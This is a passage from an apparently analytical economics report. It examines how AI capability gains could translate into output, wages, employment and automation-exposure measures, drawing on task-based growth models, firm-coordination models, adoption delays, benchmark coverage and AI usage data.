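An early jump that makes 1% of tasks free raises output by about 1%, much as Hulten's theorem predicts. A jump of the same size doubles output when it raises the share of free tasks from 98% to 99%. So if AI advances in equal jumps at equal intervals, the economy can grow at an ordinary pace for a long time and then accelerate sharply.

The enormous numbers at the bottom of the table depend on AI supplying unlimited amounts of each automated task. If AI instead made each automated task ten times as productive, automating 10% of tasks would still multiply output by 1.10, but automating 99% would multiply it by only 9.2. Materials, energy and demand would also limit output long before it rose ten-thousandfold.

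The elasticity matters even more. With other inputs fixed, making 90% of tasks free would less than double output if the elasticity were 0.2 instead of 0.5, but would multiply output by 10,000 if it were 0.8. Nobody has measured this elasticity well for the tasks AI is now learning to do, so forecasts of a late takeoff based on the weak-link formula depend heavily on a guessed value.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, fits a weak-link model to the history of US automation. Growth speeds up slowly in their projections. Output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Machines that improve quickly take over more tasks, but the tasks that people still do limit total output. Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model to past machines, which took decades to spread through the work they could do. If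 a technology learned the remaining tasks much faster, rapid growth would come sooner.

### Chains that fail at one step

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Because one bad part can ruin a product even when every other part works, Kremer's model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, all ten succeed 11% of the time. If each step's chance rises to 95%, all ten succeed 60% of the time.

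As with the freelance projects, smooth gains on single steps can produce a sharp change in whole jobs. Raising every step's success rate by one percentage point adds about 1.4 points to the job's success rate when the steps are at 80%, and about 6.6 points when they are at 95%. But the job improves over the same period as its steps, so if the steps take three years to get from 80% to 95%, the job also takes three years to get from 11% to 60%. People can also soften the effect by catching mistakes. If they corrected half the errors at each step, AI that is 80% reliable would finish 35% of the jobs instead of 11%.

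Now suppose that nine steps stay as they are while AI jumps from 5% to 95% on the tenth.

| Reliability of the other nine steps | Whole job before the jump | Whole job after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 95% | 3% | 60% |
| 99% | 5% | 87% |

In the top row, the jump turns a useless system into a poor one, and an employer would probably ignore it. In the bottom row, it makes the whole job feasible for AI. A benchmark for the tenth step would show the same jump in both cases, so we can't judge its economic importance without knowing how reliable AI is at the other steps.

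#### Automating tasks together

*O-Ring Automation* (2026), by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, also accounts for how workers divide their time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. The value of automating one task therefore depends on which others a firm has already automated.

A small example shows how this can lead to sudden adoption. A worker has three hours to make a product that requires three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the product sells for £100 times the three qualities multiplied together. Working alone, the worker spends an hour on each task and makes a product worth £100. A machine can do any task for £280, and the quality of its work improves slowly each year.

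| Quality of the machine's work | Value with no machine | One task automated, after machine costs | Two tasks automated, after machine costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | £100 | £35 | £28 |
| 1.5 | £100 | £58 | £115 |

At a machine quality of 1.4, the firm automates nothing. At 1.5, it automates two tasks at once. Automating exactly one never makes sense for this firm. The worker keeps the third task and now has three hours for it, which makes that work more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb find that this can raise workers' incomes while automation is partial.

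#### Neighbouring steps

Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues, in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study the order of the steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person only has to check the final result. If a step in the middle still needs a person, someone has to check the AI's work before that step and hand the result back to the AI afterwards.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person ten minutes, and checking the output of any unbroken run of AI steps takes eight minutes.

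| Steps AI does | Human time for the whole job |
|---|---|
| None | 50 minutes |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 44 minutes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28 minutes |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 26 minutes |
| All five | 8 minutes |

Giving AI three neighbouring steps saves 22 minutes, compared with six for three scattered ones. When AI learns step 3 after the other four, the firm saves the ten minutes that step took plus an eight-minute check, or 18 minutes in total. A firm might therefore hand step 3 to AI even if a person does it better. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for this pattern in how people use AI. The steps AI carries out tend to be next to one another, and people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered.

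If all five steps run as one chain, and the AI starts again whenever the check finds a mistake, the expected checking time is 8/p⁵ minutes, where p is the reliability of a single step. That is 48 minutes at 70%, 24 minutes at 80% and 10 minutes at 95%. At 70%, splitting the work into a chain of three steps and a chain of two would cut the expected time to 40 minutes. More reliable AI can therefore save time both by needing fewer attempts and by making longer chains worthwhile.

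This calculation assumes that checking a long chain is no harder than checking a short one. That may hold for a program with good tests, but a person who checks only the end of a long investigation may miss an error near the start.

### Wages before the last tasks are automated

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks all human tasks by complexity, which it suggests measuring by the amount of computing a machine needs for each. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises steadily, so the pace of automation depends on how many tasks lie just above it. A cluster of tasks at similar complexity produces a burst of automation, just as a cluster of thresholds produced a rapid rise in the average success rate.

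These tasks are much smaller than O\*NET's. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing that a student looks confused. The tasks are complements, as in the weak-link formula, but here capital and labour are limited. Capital does the automated tasks, and workers concentrate on the rest.

The next table applies their model with an elasticity of 0.5, one unit of labour and nine units of capital, all chosen for illustration.

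| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Automation initially raises wages, because machines supply more of everything that people's work depends on. After about 70%, wages fall quickly. People are then competing for a small number of remaining tasks while machines have to cover more and more, so labour is no longer so scarce. At 90%, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital, even though a tenth of tasks still need people. That turning point comes when the automated share reaches

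capital / (capital + labour)

As the automated share rises from 70% to 90%, wages fall by more than three-quarters, while output rises by less than half. A worker in this economy could reasonably feel that AI had arrived suddenly, even though the automated share rose smoothly.

The table holds capital fixed, but automation makes investment more profitable. With 19 units of capital instead of nine, the turning point would move to 95%. Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of harder tasks remains, and wages recover once enough capital has built up.

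In the model, machines eventually do every task if task complexity has a maximum, and wages then collapse. Wages can rise forever if complexity has no maximum and enough very hard tasks remain. One simulation assumes that machines do every task within 20 years, and another assumes five. In both, the economy grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual case.

The model puts all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, which is a strong assumption. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath but still failed most freelance projects. If tasks have several kinds of difficulty, AI will fail some tasks that look easier than ones it can already do, and those tasks could hold back output for longer than the model implies.

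### Firms made of AI agents

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), presents a model in which the ability to work together matters more than ability at individual tasks. The model separates competence, which covers skills such as coding, from coordination, which determines how well a firm copes with growing larger.

In their example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores on the two skills, so a coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would have a competence of 3, so it would beat any of these people in an individual test but remain well below the mixed firm. This is one reason models can overtake people on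 benchmarks without replacing the organisations those people work in.

In the example, output per worker first rises with a firm's size, because people can specialise, and then falls, because they spend more time keeping one another informed. With average coordination c, the best size is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Firms are most productive at a size of six when their coordination level is 0.75, the level the coders and writers have. The most productive size rises to 34 at a level of 0.95 and to 174 at 0.99. Above 1, bigger firms are always more productive. Higher competence makes a firm more productive at every size but doesn't change which size is most productive.

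Under this equation, a small improvement could matter a great deal near the threshold. Going from 0.75 to 0.76 raises the best size from 6 to 6.3, but going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the best size. In a very large market, once AI coordination passes the threshold, production concentrates in firms almost as big as the market itself. Imas and colleagues say that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI suppliers would probably prevent such extreme concentration.

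#### Gradual and sudden displacement

The paper gives conditions under which people lose work gradually or all at once. These depend on the highest output per member that a firm can achieve with each mix of people and AI. If mixed firms can produce more per member than an average of all-human and all-AI firms, for instance because people write well and AI codes well, firms employ both and gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. In one simulation, the number of specialists falls continuously from 4.6 to zero as the AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.3.

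If mixing people and AI makes a firm less productive than that average, people and AI work in separate firms. Human firms then survive only while they produce more per pound than AI firms. In another simulation, the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero.

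There may be warning before the change. In the model, when AI firms are competing with human ones, the wage equals the cost of an AI copy times the ratio of human to AI output, unless that is below the lowest wage people will accept. Suppose human firms produce 8 units per person, an AI copy costs 1, and people won't work for less than 1.

| Output per AI copy | Wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|
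| 4 | 2.00 | All |
| 6 | 1.33 | All |
| 7.9 | 1.01 | All |
| 8.1 | No one works for the wage on offer | None |

Wages fall throughout, but employment shows no sign of trouble until the end. In a summary of the research, Imas similarly expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before employment. This would be useful for policymakers to know, since they often watch the unemployment rate most closely. However, the table assumes flexible pay. If contracts or minimum wages keep pay above what human firms can afford, jobs will disappear sooner.

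An economy can also go through both stages. Mixed firms may shed workers gradually while AI coordinates badly, then lose out to all-AI firms once AI coordinates well. A steady trend in employment is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the transition will be steady.

#### How close AI is to the threshold

Current AI appears to be well below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord that the output of a team of agents grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, whereas the threshold is a power of 1. Ten times as many agents would then produce about three to five times as much. These estimates leave out the value of getting an answer sooner, which is a main reason to use many agents at once.

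The accompanying DeepMind Institute essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), argues that tests of single agents miss this kind of progress. Most current benchmarks give each task to one agent. The paper suggests instead measuring how output changes with the number of identical agents while holding the computing power per agent fixed.

There is still little evidence that coordination is what holds back the economy. The model can explain why employment has changed little so far, but so can slow adoption, unreliable work or a shortage of information that AI can use. Its sharpest results also come from examples the researchers chose, and they warn that these results are not forecasts. Online freelancing may be the closest real case of people competing directly with AI firms, since most freelancers work alone. Studies cited in the paper found that the number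 of jobs and freelancers' earnings fell after chatbots arrived. The model predicts this fall in demand, but the fall doesn't show that a threshold caused it.

### A jump in AI research

Most skills matter to the economy in proportion to how much work uses them. AI research is an exception, because getting better at it could speed up progress on every other task. If so, Hulten's theorem would greatly understate the importance of AI research by weighting it by its share of national costs.

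The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

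The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

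A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected the supporting evidence. Its assessment is therefore stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, but weaker than a study that others can reproduce.

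This result does not establish a jump across the whole economy, because gains in mathematics and coding alone could make the index rise twice as fast. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

#### Bottlenecks in the research loop

Research is itself a set of complementary tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a share s of research became eight times as productive and the rest stayed the same, the weak-link formula would give

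speed of research = 1 / (1 − s + s/8)

If s were 57%, research would go twice as fast, and making that 57% infinitely productive would raise the speed to only 2.3 times the original. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic, but it shows how a huge gain in coding could produce a moderate gain in research. Further gains would be small until AI also improved at choosing experiments or interpreting results.

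On the other hand, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If AI also improves at the remaining tasks, the limit moves. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it instead doubled each year, from two to four to eight times the old rate, those three years would bring 14 years' worth.

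In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from them were low.

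One year of faster progress is too little to show that each improvement in AI leads to a larger one. If improvements compounded in this way, the pace of progress would keep rising. A one-off doubling of the pace would bring each capability sooner but wouldn't cause a runaway acceleration. The pace over the next few model generations should help show which is happening, if developers allow it to be measured.

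### Adoption costs and delays

Even if AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks, firms may start using it at different times. Let G(x) be the share of firms that adopt AI for a task within x years of its becoming possible, and let Tᵢ be the date when AI can first do task i. Then

share of work AI does at time t = weighted average of G(t − Tᵢ) over all tasks

Averaging over tasks smooths out capability jumps that happen on different dates, and delays in adoption smooth out even those that happen together. If AI became able to do 20% of all work overnight, and firms adopted it evenly over ten years, its share of work would rise by two percentage points a year. If they adopted it within one year, its share would rise by the full 20 points that year.

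Electricity is the usual example of a slow change. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors drove only about 5% of American factory machinery at the turn of the century and about half around 1920. Factories built around a central steam engine gained little from replacing it with an electric motor. The larger gains came when owners redesigned buildings and gave each machine its own motor. AI needs less construction, so the delay could be much shorter, but firms may still have to redesign jobs and records before they benefit.

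Fixed costs are one reason firms adopt AI at different times. Suppose it costs £60,000 to reorganise a task around AI, and firms want to recover the money within a year. If AI saves 30% of the task's cost, it is worthwhile only for firms that spend at least £200,000 a year on the task. If the saving rises to 60%, the threshold falls to £100,000. As AI improves, adoption spreads from firms that spend heavily on the task to those that spend less, even when every firm knows exactly what AI can do.

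#### Checking the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the main limit is the time people need to verify AI's work. The cost of producing work falls with the cost of computing, but people can't read or investigate much faster than before. They argue that early chatbots and image generators spread quickly because a user can judge a short answer or a picture in seconds.

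A report might take an hour to write and 20 minutes to check. If a person had to check every report, even a perfect, free AI would at most triple the number they could produce. If the firm trusted the AI enough to check only one report in ten, the average checking time would fall to two minutes per report, and the person could produce up to 30 times as many as without AI.

Firms may also cut back on checking AI's work too early. Catalini and colleagues warn that a company can profit from using unverified AI while other people bear part of the risk. Firms would then adopt AI faster than its reliability justifies, and measured output would overstate the real value of what they produce. They also doubt that AI checkers solve the problem, because a checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

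#### When adoption itself jumps

The smoothing depends on firms deciding separately. If thousands of letting offices use the same software and the supplier adds an AI feature in one update, most of them could adopt it in the same week. A regulator that begins to accept AI-written documents could have a similar effect. G would then be steep, and a jump in capability would reach the economy with little delay.

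New firms can also avoid the delays that old ones face. Imas and colleagues cite research in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. An old firm may need years to reorganise, but it won't have that long if a new competitor can undercut it. It is therefore useful to track how fast AI-based firms gain customers, as well as how many existing firms say they use AI.

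### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms in one model of the economy through 2030. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and displaces workers, who must then look for jobs in other occupations. The model also includes effects on innovation. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper in September.

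| Scenario | Effect on output by 2030 | Effect on workers by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth | Unemployment rises by 0.1 points |
| Substantial | GDP rises by 8% | Cognitive employment falls by 4% |
| Extreme | GDP grows by 15% a year | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the share of national income that goes to workers falls from 60% to 45%. Total labour income could still rise, because GDP would only need to grow by a third to offset the smaller share, which takes about two years at 15% annual growth. But there would be a large income gap between people who kept their jobs and people who lost them.

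Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults about what they expected from AI. Answers varied widely, but the median respondent's expectations were consistent with the substantial scenario. The survey shows which future people find plausible, but it provides little evidence about which one is likely.

The model takes the future path of AI ability as an input, so it can't show whether that path will be smooth. It is useful for showing how much the results differ between paths over only four years. A government planning for the modest scenario would hardly need to expand unemployment support, but in the extreme scenario it would have to support millions of people who had previously held secure office jobs.

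## Measuring automation exposure when averages mislead

A government that wants to know which of these scenarios it is heading for needs to find out which jobs AI could affect. Economists usually try to measure this with automation exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The score is an average over tasks, so it can hide jumps, just as a benchmark average can. It also depends on cut-offs and weights, which can create apparent jumps.

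### From task labels to a score

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gave each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks one of three labels, and other researchers still use the resulting scores. A task is directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. It is partly exposed if that would require extra software built around the model. Otherwise it isn't exposed. The labels don't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

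The next step turns labels into numbers and averages them over an occupation:

exposure = sum of (weight of task × label) / sum of weights

The main measure counts a directly exposed task as 1, a partly exposed task as 0.5 and any other task as 0. Core tasks get twice the weight of supplemental ones. For example, a hypothetical occupation might have four core tasks labelled 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and two supplemental tasks labelled 1 and 0. The weights add up to 10 and the weighted labels to 5, so its exposure is 50%. It would be 30% if partly exposed tasks counted as 0, and 70% if they counted as 1.

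The national figures depend heavily on how much weight partly exposed tasks get. By the human labels, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if partly exposed tasks count for nothing, but up to 49% do if those tasks count in full. The 19% figure, which journalists and policymakers are most likely to have seen, comes from giving those tasks half weight.

The labels are also uncertain. Human annotators and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 80.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22, which implies that GPT-4 picked out about a third of the tasks that people had picked. Agreement was much better when the researchers also counted partly exposed tasks, and when they averaged over whole occupations. The scores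 are therefore more useful for comparing occupations than for predicting which tasks in an occupation AI will take over.

Annotators labelled many tasks indirectly, by labelling one of 2,087 broader work activities that O\*NET links to them. One activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, covers both online merchants and the cashiers who serve gamblers in person. If an annotator changed that activity's label to show more exposure, measured exposure would rise in both occupations, even if AI had improved at the work of only one.

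O\*NET's task lists are also incomplete. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET, or about 13 per occupation. With equal weights, an occupation with 12 of its 20 listed tasks exposed would score 60%. Adding 13 missing tasks, two of them exposed, would lower the score to 42%. The score would rise instead if at least eight of the 13 were exposed.

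### How a cut-off sets the date of a jump

Eloundou and colleagues call their 50% cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because annotators could understand it easily and because they expected real time savings to be smaller than their estimates. Mertens and colleagues used a 10% cut-off for the MIT survey, which 63% of tasks met, whereas Eloundou and colleagues labelled only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed.

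The cut-off clearly explains some of the gap, but not all of it. In their instructions, the MIT researchers describe AI as saving between 25% and 50% of the time on tasks such as drafting a report for an expert to finish. Their filter includes such tasks, which a 50% cut-off would exclude. But they also used a later model to label tasks and told it to consider technology expected within the next one to two years.

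In the survey, AI produced usable work on 60% of attempts, but these covered only tasks that had passed the filter. If those tasks are typical of everything the filter admitted, and AI can do none of the tasks it excluded, the success rate across all O\*NET tasks would be about 38%.

A cut-off can also make steady progress look sudden. In the next table, the time AI saves varies across tasks along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the average saving rises by 10 points a year.

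| Year | Average time saved | Tasks above a 10% cut-off | Tasks above a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 30% | 98% | 2% |
| 4 | 40% | 99.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% | 84% |

Someone using the 10% cut-off would conclude that the big change came at the start and little has happened since year 3, while someone using the 50% cut-off would see almost no change until year 3 and then a surge. Time savings probably vary much more between tasks than in this example, which would make both measures rise more gradually, but they would still rise fastest at different times.

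The MIT classifier sorted tasks into five bands by time saved, from under 10% to over 75%. If everyone who repeated the labelling reported the share of tasks in each band, readers could see whether the time saved had changed a lot or only enough to move tasks across a threshold.

Many published exposure scores can't show a jump in AI capability because nobody has updated them. The labels in *GPTs are GPTs* reflect what language models could do in early 2023. A 2026 study that uses them can test whether occupations that looked exposed in 2023 have fared differently since, but it can't show which additional tasks AI can now do.

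### Two occupations with the same average

An occupation's average AI success rate can hide how success varies across tasks. Suppose billing clerks and event planners each have ten equally important tasks, and AI's average success rate is 70% in both occupations. AI gets each of the clerks' tasks right 70% of the time. For the planners, it always succeeds at seven tasks and always fails at the other three, which include calming an angry client at the venue.

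Now AI improves a little. Each of the clerks' tasks goes from 70% to 80%, so a clerk who checks AI drafts finds a third fewer mistakes. For the planners, nothing might change, because the three remaining tasks might still be out of reach. Or the improvement might be just enough to take one of them from 0% to 100%. The planners' average would then also rise to 80%, and the two occupations would still look the same.

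An exposure score with a cut-off separates them, but misleadingly. A task counts as exposed in the table if AI succeeds at it more than 75% of the time. The table also shows how often AI would get all ten tasks right in a row if errors were independent.

| Average success | Clerks' tasks exposed | Planners' tasks exposed | Clerks' whole job right | Planners' whole job right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
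| 70% | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 11% | 0% |
| 90% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 35% | 0% |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

The clerks' exposure rises from none of their tasks to all of them, although AI has improved only gradually at each one. The planners' exposure rises by only one task in ten, even though AI has gone from being unable to do that task to doing it perfectly. An analyst using exposure to look for sudden improvement would wrongly pick the clerks over the planners.

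Reporting the standard deviation across tasks alongside the average would help a lot. The clerks and the planners both average 70%, but the standard deviation is zero for the clerks and 46 percentage points for the planners. The planners would still need to know which three tasks AI can't do, and how close it is to doing them.

### Weighting tasks, hours, wages and people

To estimate exposure across the whole economy, researchers have to decide how to weight each occupation. In a hypothetical economy, one million accountants earn $90,000 a year and three million care assistants earn $30,000. Everyone works the same hours. AI can do 12 of the accountants' 20 tasks, and those 12 take up 40% of their time. It can also do three of the care assistants' ten tasks, mostly paperwork, and those three take up 10% of their time.

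| Weighting | Exposure of the economy | Rise when AI learns one more accounting task |
|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | 50% | 3.3 points |
| Every occupation equal, tasks equal within each | 45% | 2.5 points |
| Occupations by employment, tasks equal within each | 37.5% | 1.25 points |
| Hours worked | 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| Wages paid | 25% | 15 points |

The last column assumes the new task takes 30% of accountants' time. The same jump adds 1.25 points under one weighting and 15 under another, so a claim that exposure "jumped" means little without the weights.

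Weighting by wages is closest to Hulten's theorem in the previous section, so it suits questions about total output. Counting workers is better for planning unemployment support, since a care assistant who loses a job needs help as much as an accountant does. Weighting by hours is better than counting tasks for measuring how much work AI could do, because O\*NET may divide one occupation's work much more finely than another's.

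Eloundou and colleagues also tried weighting tasks by O\*NET's ratings of their importance and found no significant change in their results. They acknowledge that ignoring importance produces some odd results, such as a fairly high exposure score for barbers. A barber may have several clerical tasks on the list, but cutting hair takes up most of the day.

Headlines often add a second cut-off by counting only workers who have more than half of their tasks exposed. Suppose an occupation has two million workers and ten equal tasks. If AI can do five of the tasks, none of the workers count, but once it can do a sixth, all two million do. Also reporting the workers' average exposure would show a rise from 50% to 60%.

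### Benchmarks for a small part of the economy

Labels are only opinions about what AI could do. Testing AI would be better, but most work has no suitable test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a language model to match questions from 29 benchmarks to tasks in O\*NET, and counts a task as covered if at least five questions match it. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a covered task, and six of the 22 job families have none.

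Coverage is best in computer and mathematical work, where 29 of 36 occupations have a covered task, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and nine of 62 in education. Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with large total wages. For example, they cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any done by legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

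Mercor sells evaluations and training data, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Foody, who runs the company, announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, partly to expand this business. Mercor's own APEX benchmarks are among the 29, and the company says it hopes to help fill the gaps on the map.

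It also notes that the map's list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks from each job family and left out those that the best models have nearly mastered. The true share of uncovered hours is therefore probably below 90%, but coverage would have to be several times higher before benchmarks represented most work.

Benchmarks favour work that is easy to score, and a larger set of tasks chosen in the same way would have the same bias. This is a bigger problem than the number of tasks covered. A random sample of 924 tasks from O\*NET would be enough to estimate the share that AI can do to within about three percentage points. Opinion polls rely on samples of similar size.

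This selection can make a jump on a few tasks look like a jump across the economy. Suppose AI goes from 5% to 95% on 92 of the covered tasks, most of them in software, and improves at nothing else. The average over the covered tasks rises by nine points, but the average over all tasks rises by less than half a point. The selection can also hide a broader jump. If AI made the same leap on 2,000 tasks that no benchmark covers, the average over all tasks would rise by almost ten points, but benchmark scores would not change.

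#### A local jump in accounting

For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), Mercor gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored close to zero on the same tasks, its o3 model passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

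This was fast progress, but the average passed through several intermediate scores. With only four tasks, an average of 69% could mean that AI had improved at all of them or had mastered some and not others. Twenty correct attempts out of 20 also do not prove that a model is perfect, since one with a true success rate of 90% would get them all right about one time in eight.

Barton points out that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth. This is compatible with AI's improvement on the accounting test, because the test's four well-defined tasks are a small part of accounting. Accountants also have to collect missing records, question clients and take responsibility for the result. The test doesn't show how many of those other tasks AI improved at over the same period.

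### What people use AI for

AI usage records cover far more occupations than benchmarks do. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use its Claude models across hundreds of occupations and every US state, and whether they delegate work to the AI or collaborate with it. Mertens and colleagues cite a Microsoft study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and others that similarly matches AI conversations to O\*NET tasks. Both measure what people ask AI to do, which may differ from what it can do well.

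In March 2026, Anthropic combined its usage data with the labels from *GPTs are GPTs* to create a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it enough in work-related settings. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works alongside the AI gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

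In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were theoretically exposed, but observed exposure, which reflects actual use, was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers had zero observed exposure because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data to count.

The gap may include work that AI can't yet do, but use can also be low for many other reasons. Anthropic gives the example of authorising prescription refills, which Eloundou and colleagues labelled as fully exposed. Anthropic found nobody using Claude for this in its records, although a language model could probably speed it up. Legal rules, unsuitable software and the need for human checks can keep use at zero even after AI becomes able to do a task.

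Cost can have the same effect. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes MIT research that found computer vision automation would be financially attractive for less than 4% of US labour compensation. The researchers concluded that AI's overall effect could be more gradual than exposure scores suggest.

Observed exposure can also rise without any change in capability. For example, a task that fills 20% of an occupation's time adds 10 points to the occupation's observed exposure while people work on it with Claude. If a software company connects the same model to the office's records and automates the task, the task adds 20 points. A price cut or a few large customers switching from one AI company to another could produce a similar rise.

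The reverse error is also possible. People may use AI heavily for work it does badly, because a poor first draft still saves them time or because they don't notice the mistakes. Usage records include no independent check of the results. Even a reliable measure of satisfaction would leave out tasks that people tried once and gave up on or never tried.

Usage data are still valuable for tracking adoption, but distinguishing quick adoption from slow adoption also requires capability tests. If use rises within weeks of tests showing that AI has mastered a task, adoption is quick in that occupation. If use remains low for years, the delays described in the previous section are probably the reason.

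### Jobs, hiring and pay

If AI suddenly replaced workers in exposed occupations, their unemployment rate should rise. Anthropic tested this with the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30% who had none. The gap in unemployment between the two groups had not changed significantly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

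Anthropic's test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it is good evidence against mass unemployment in exposed work up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence against a jump in unemployment in a single occupation. If an occupation employed 2% of the highly exposed workers and 40% of its workers suddenly lost their jobs, unemployment in the whole group would rise by only 0.8 points, too little for the test to detect.

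Hiring shows more movement. Anthropic found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, although this was barely statistically significant. There was no such fall among older workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company, which are much more detailed. By September 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. (They issued a revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026.)

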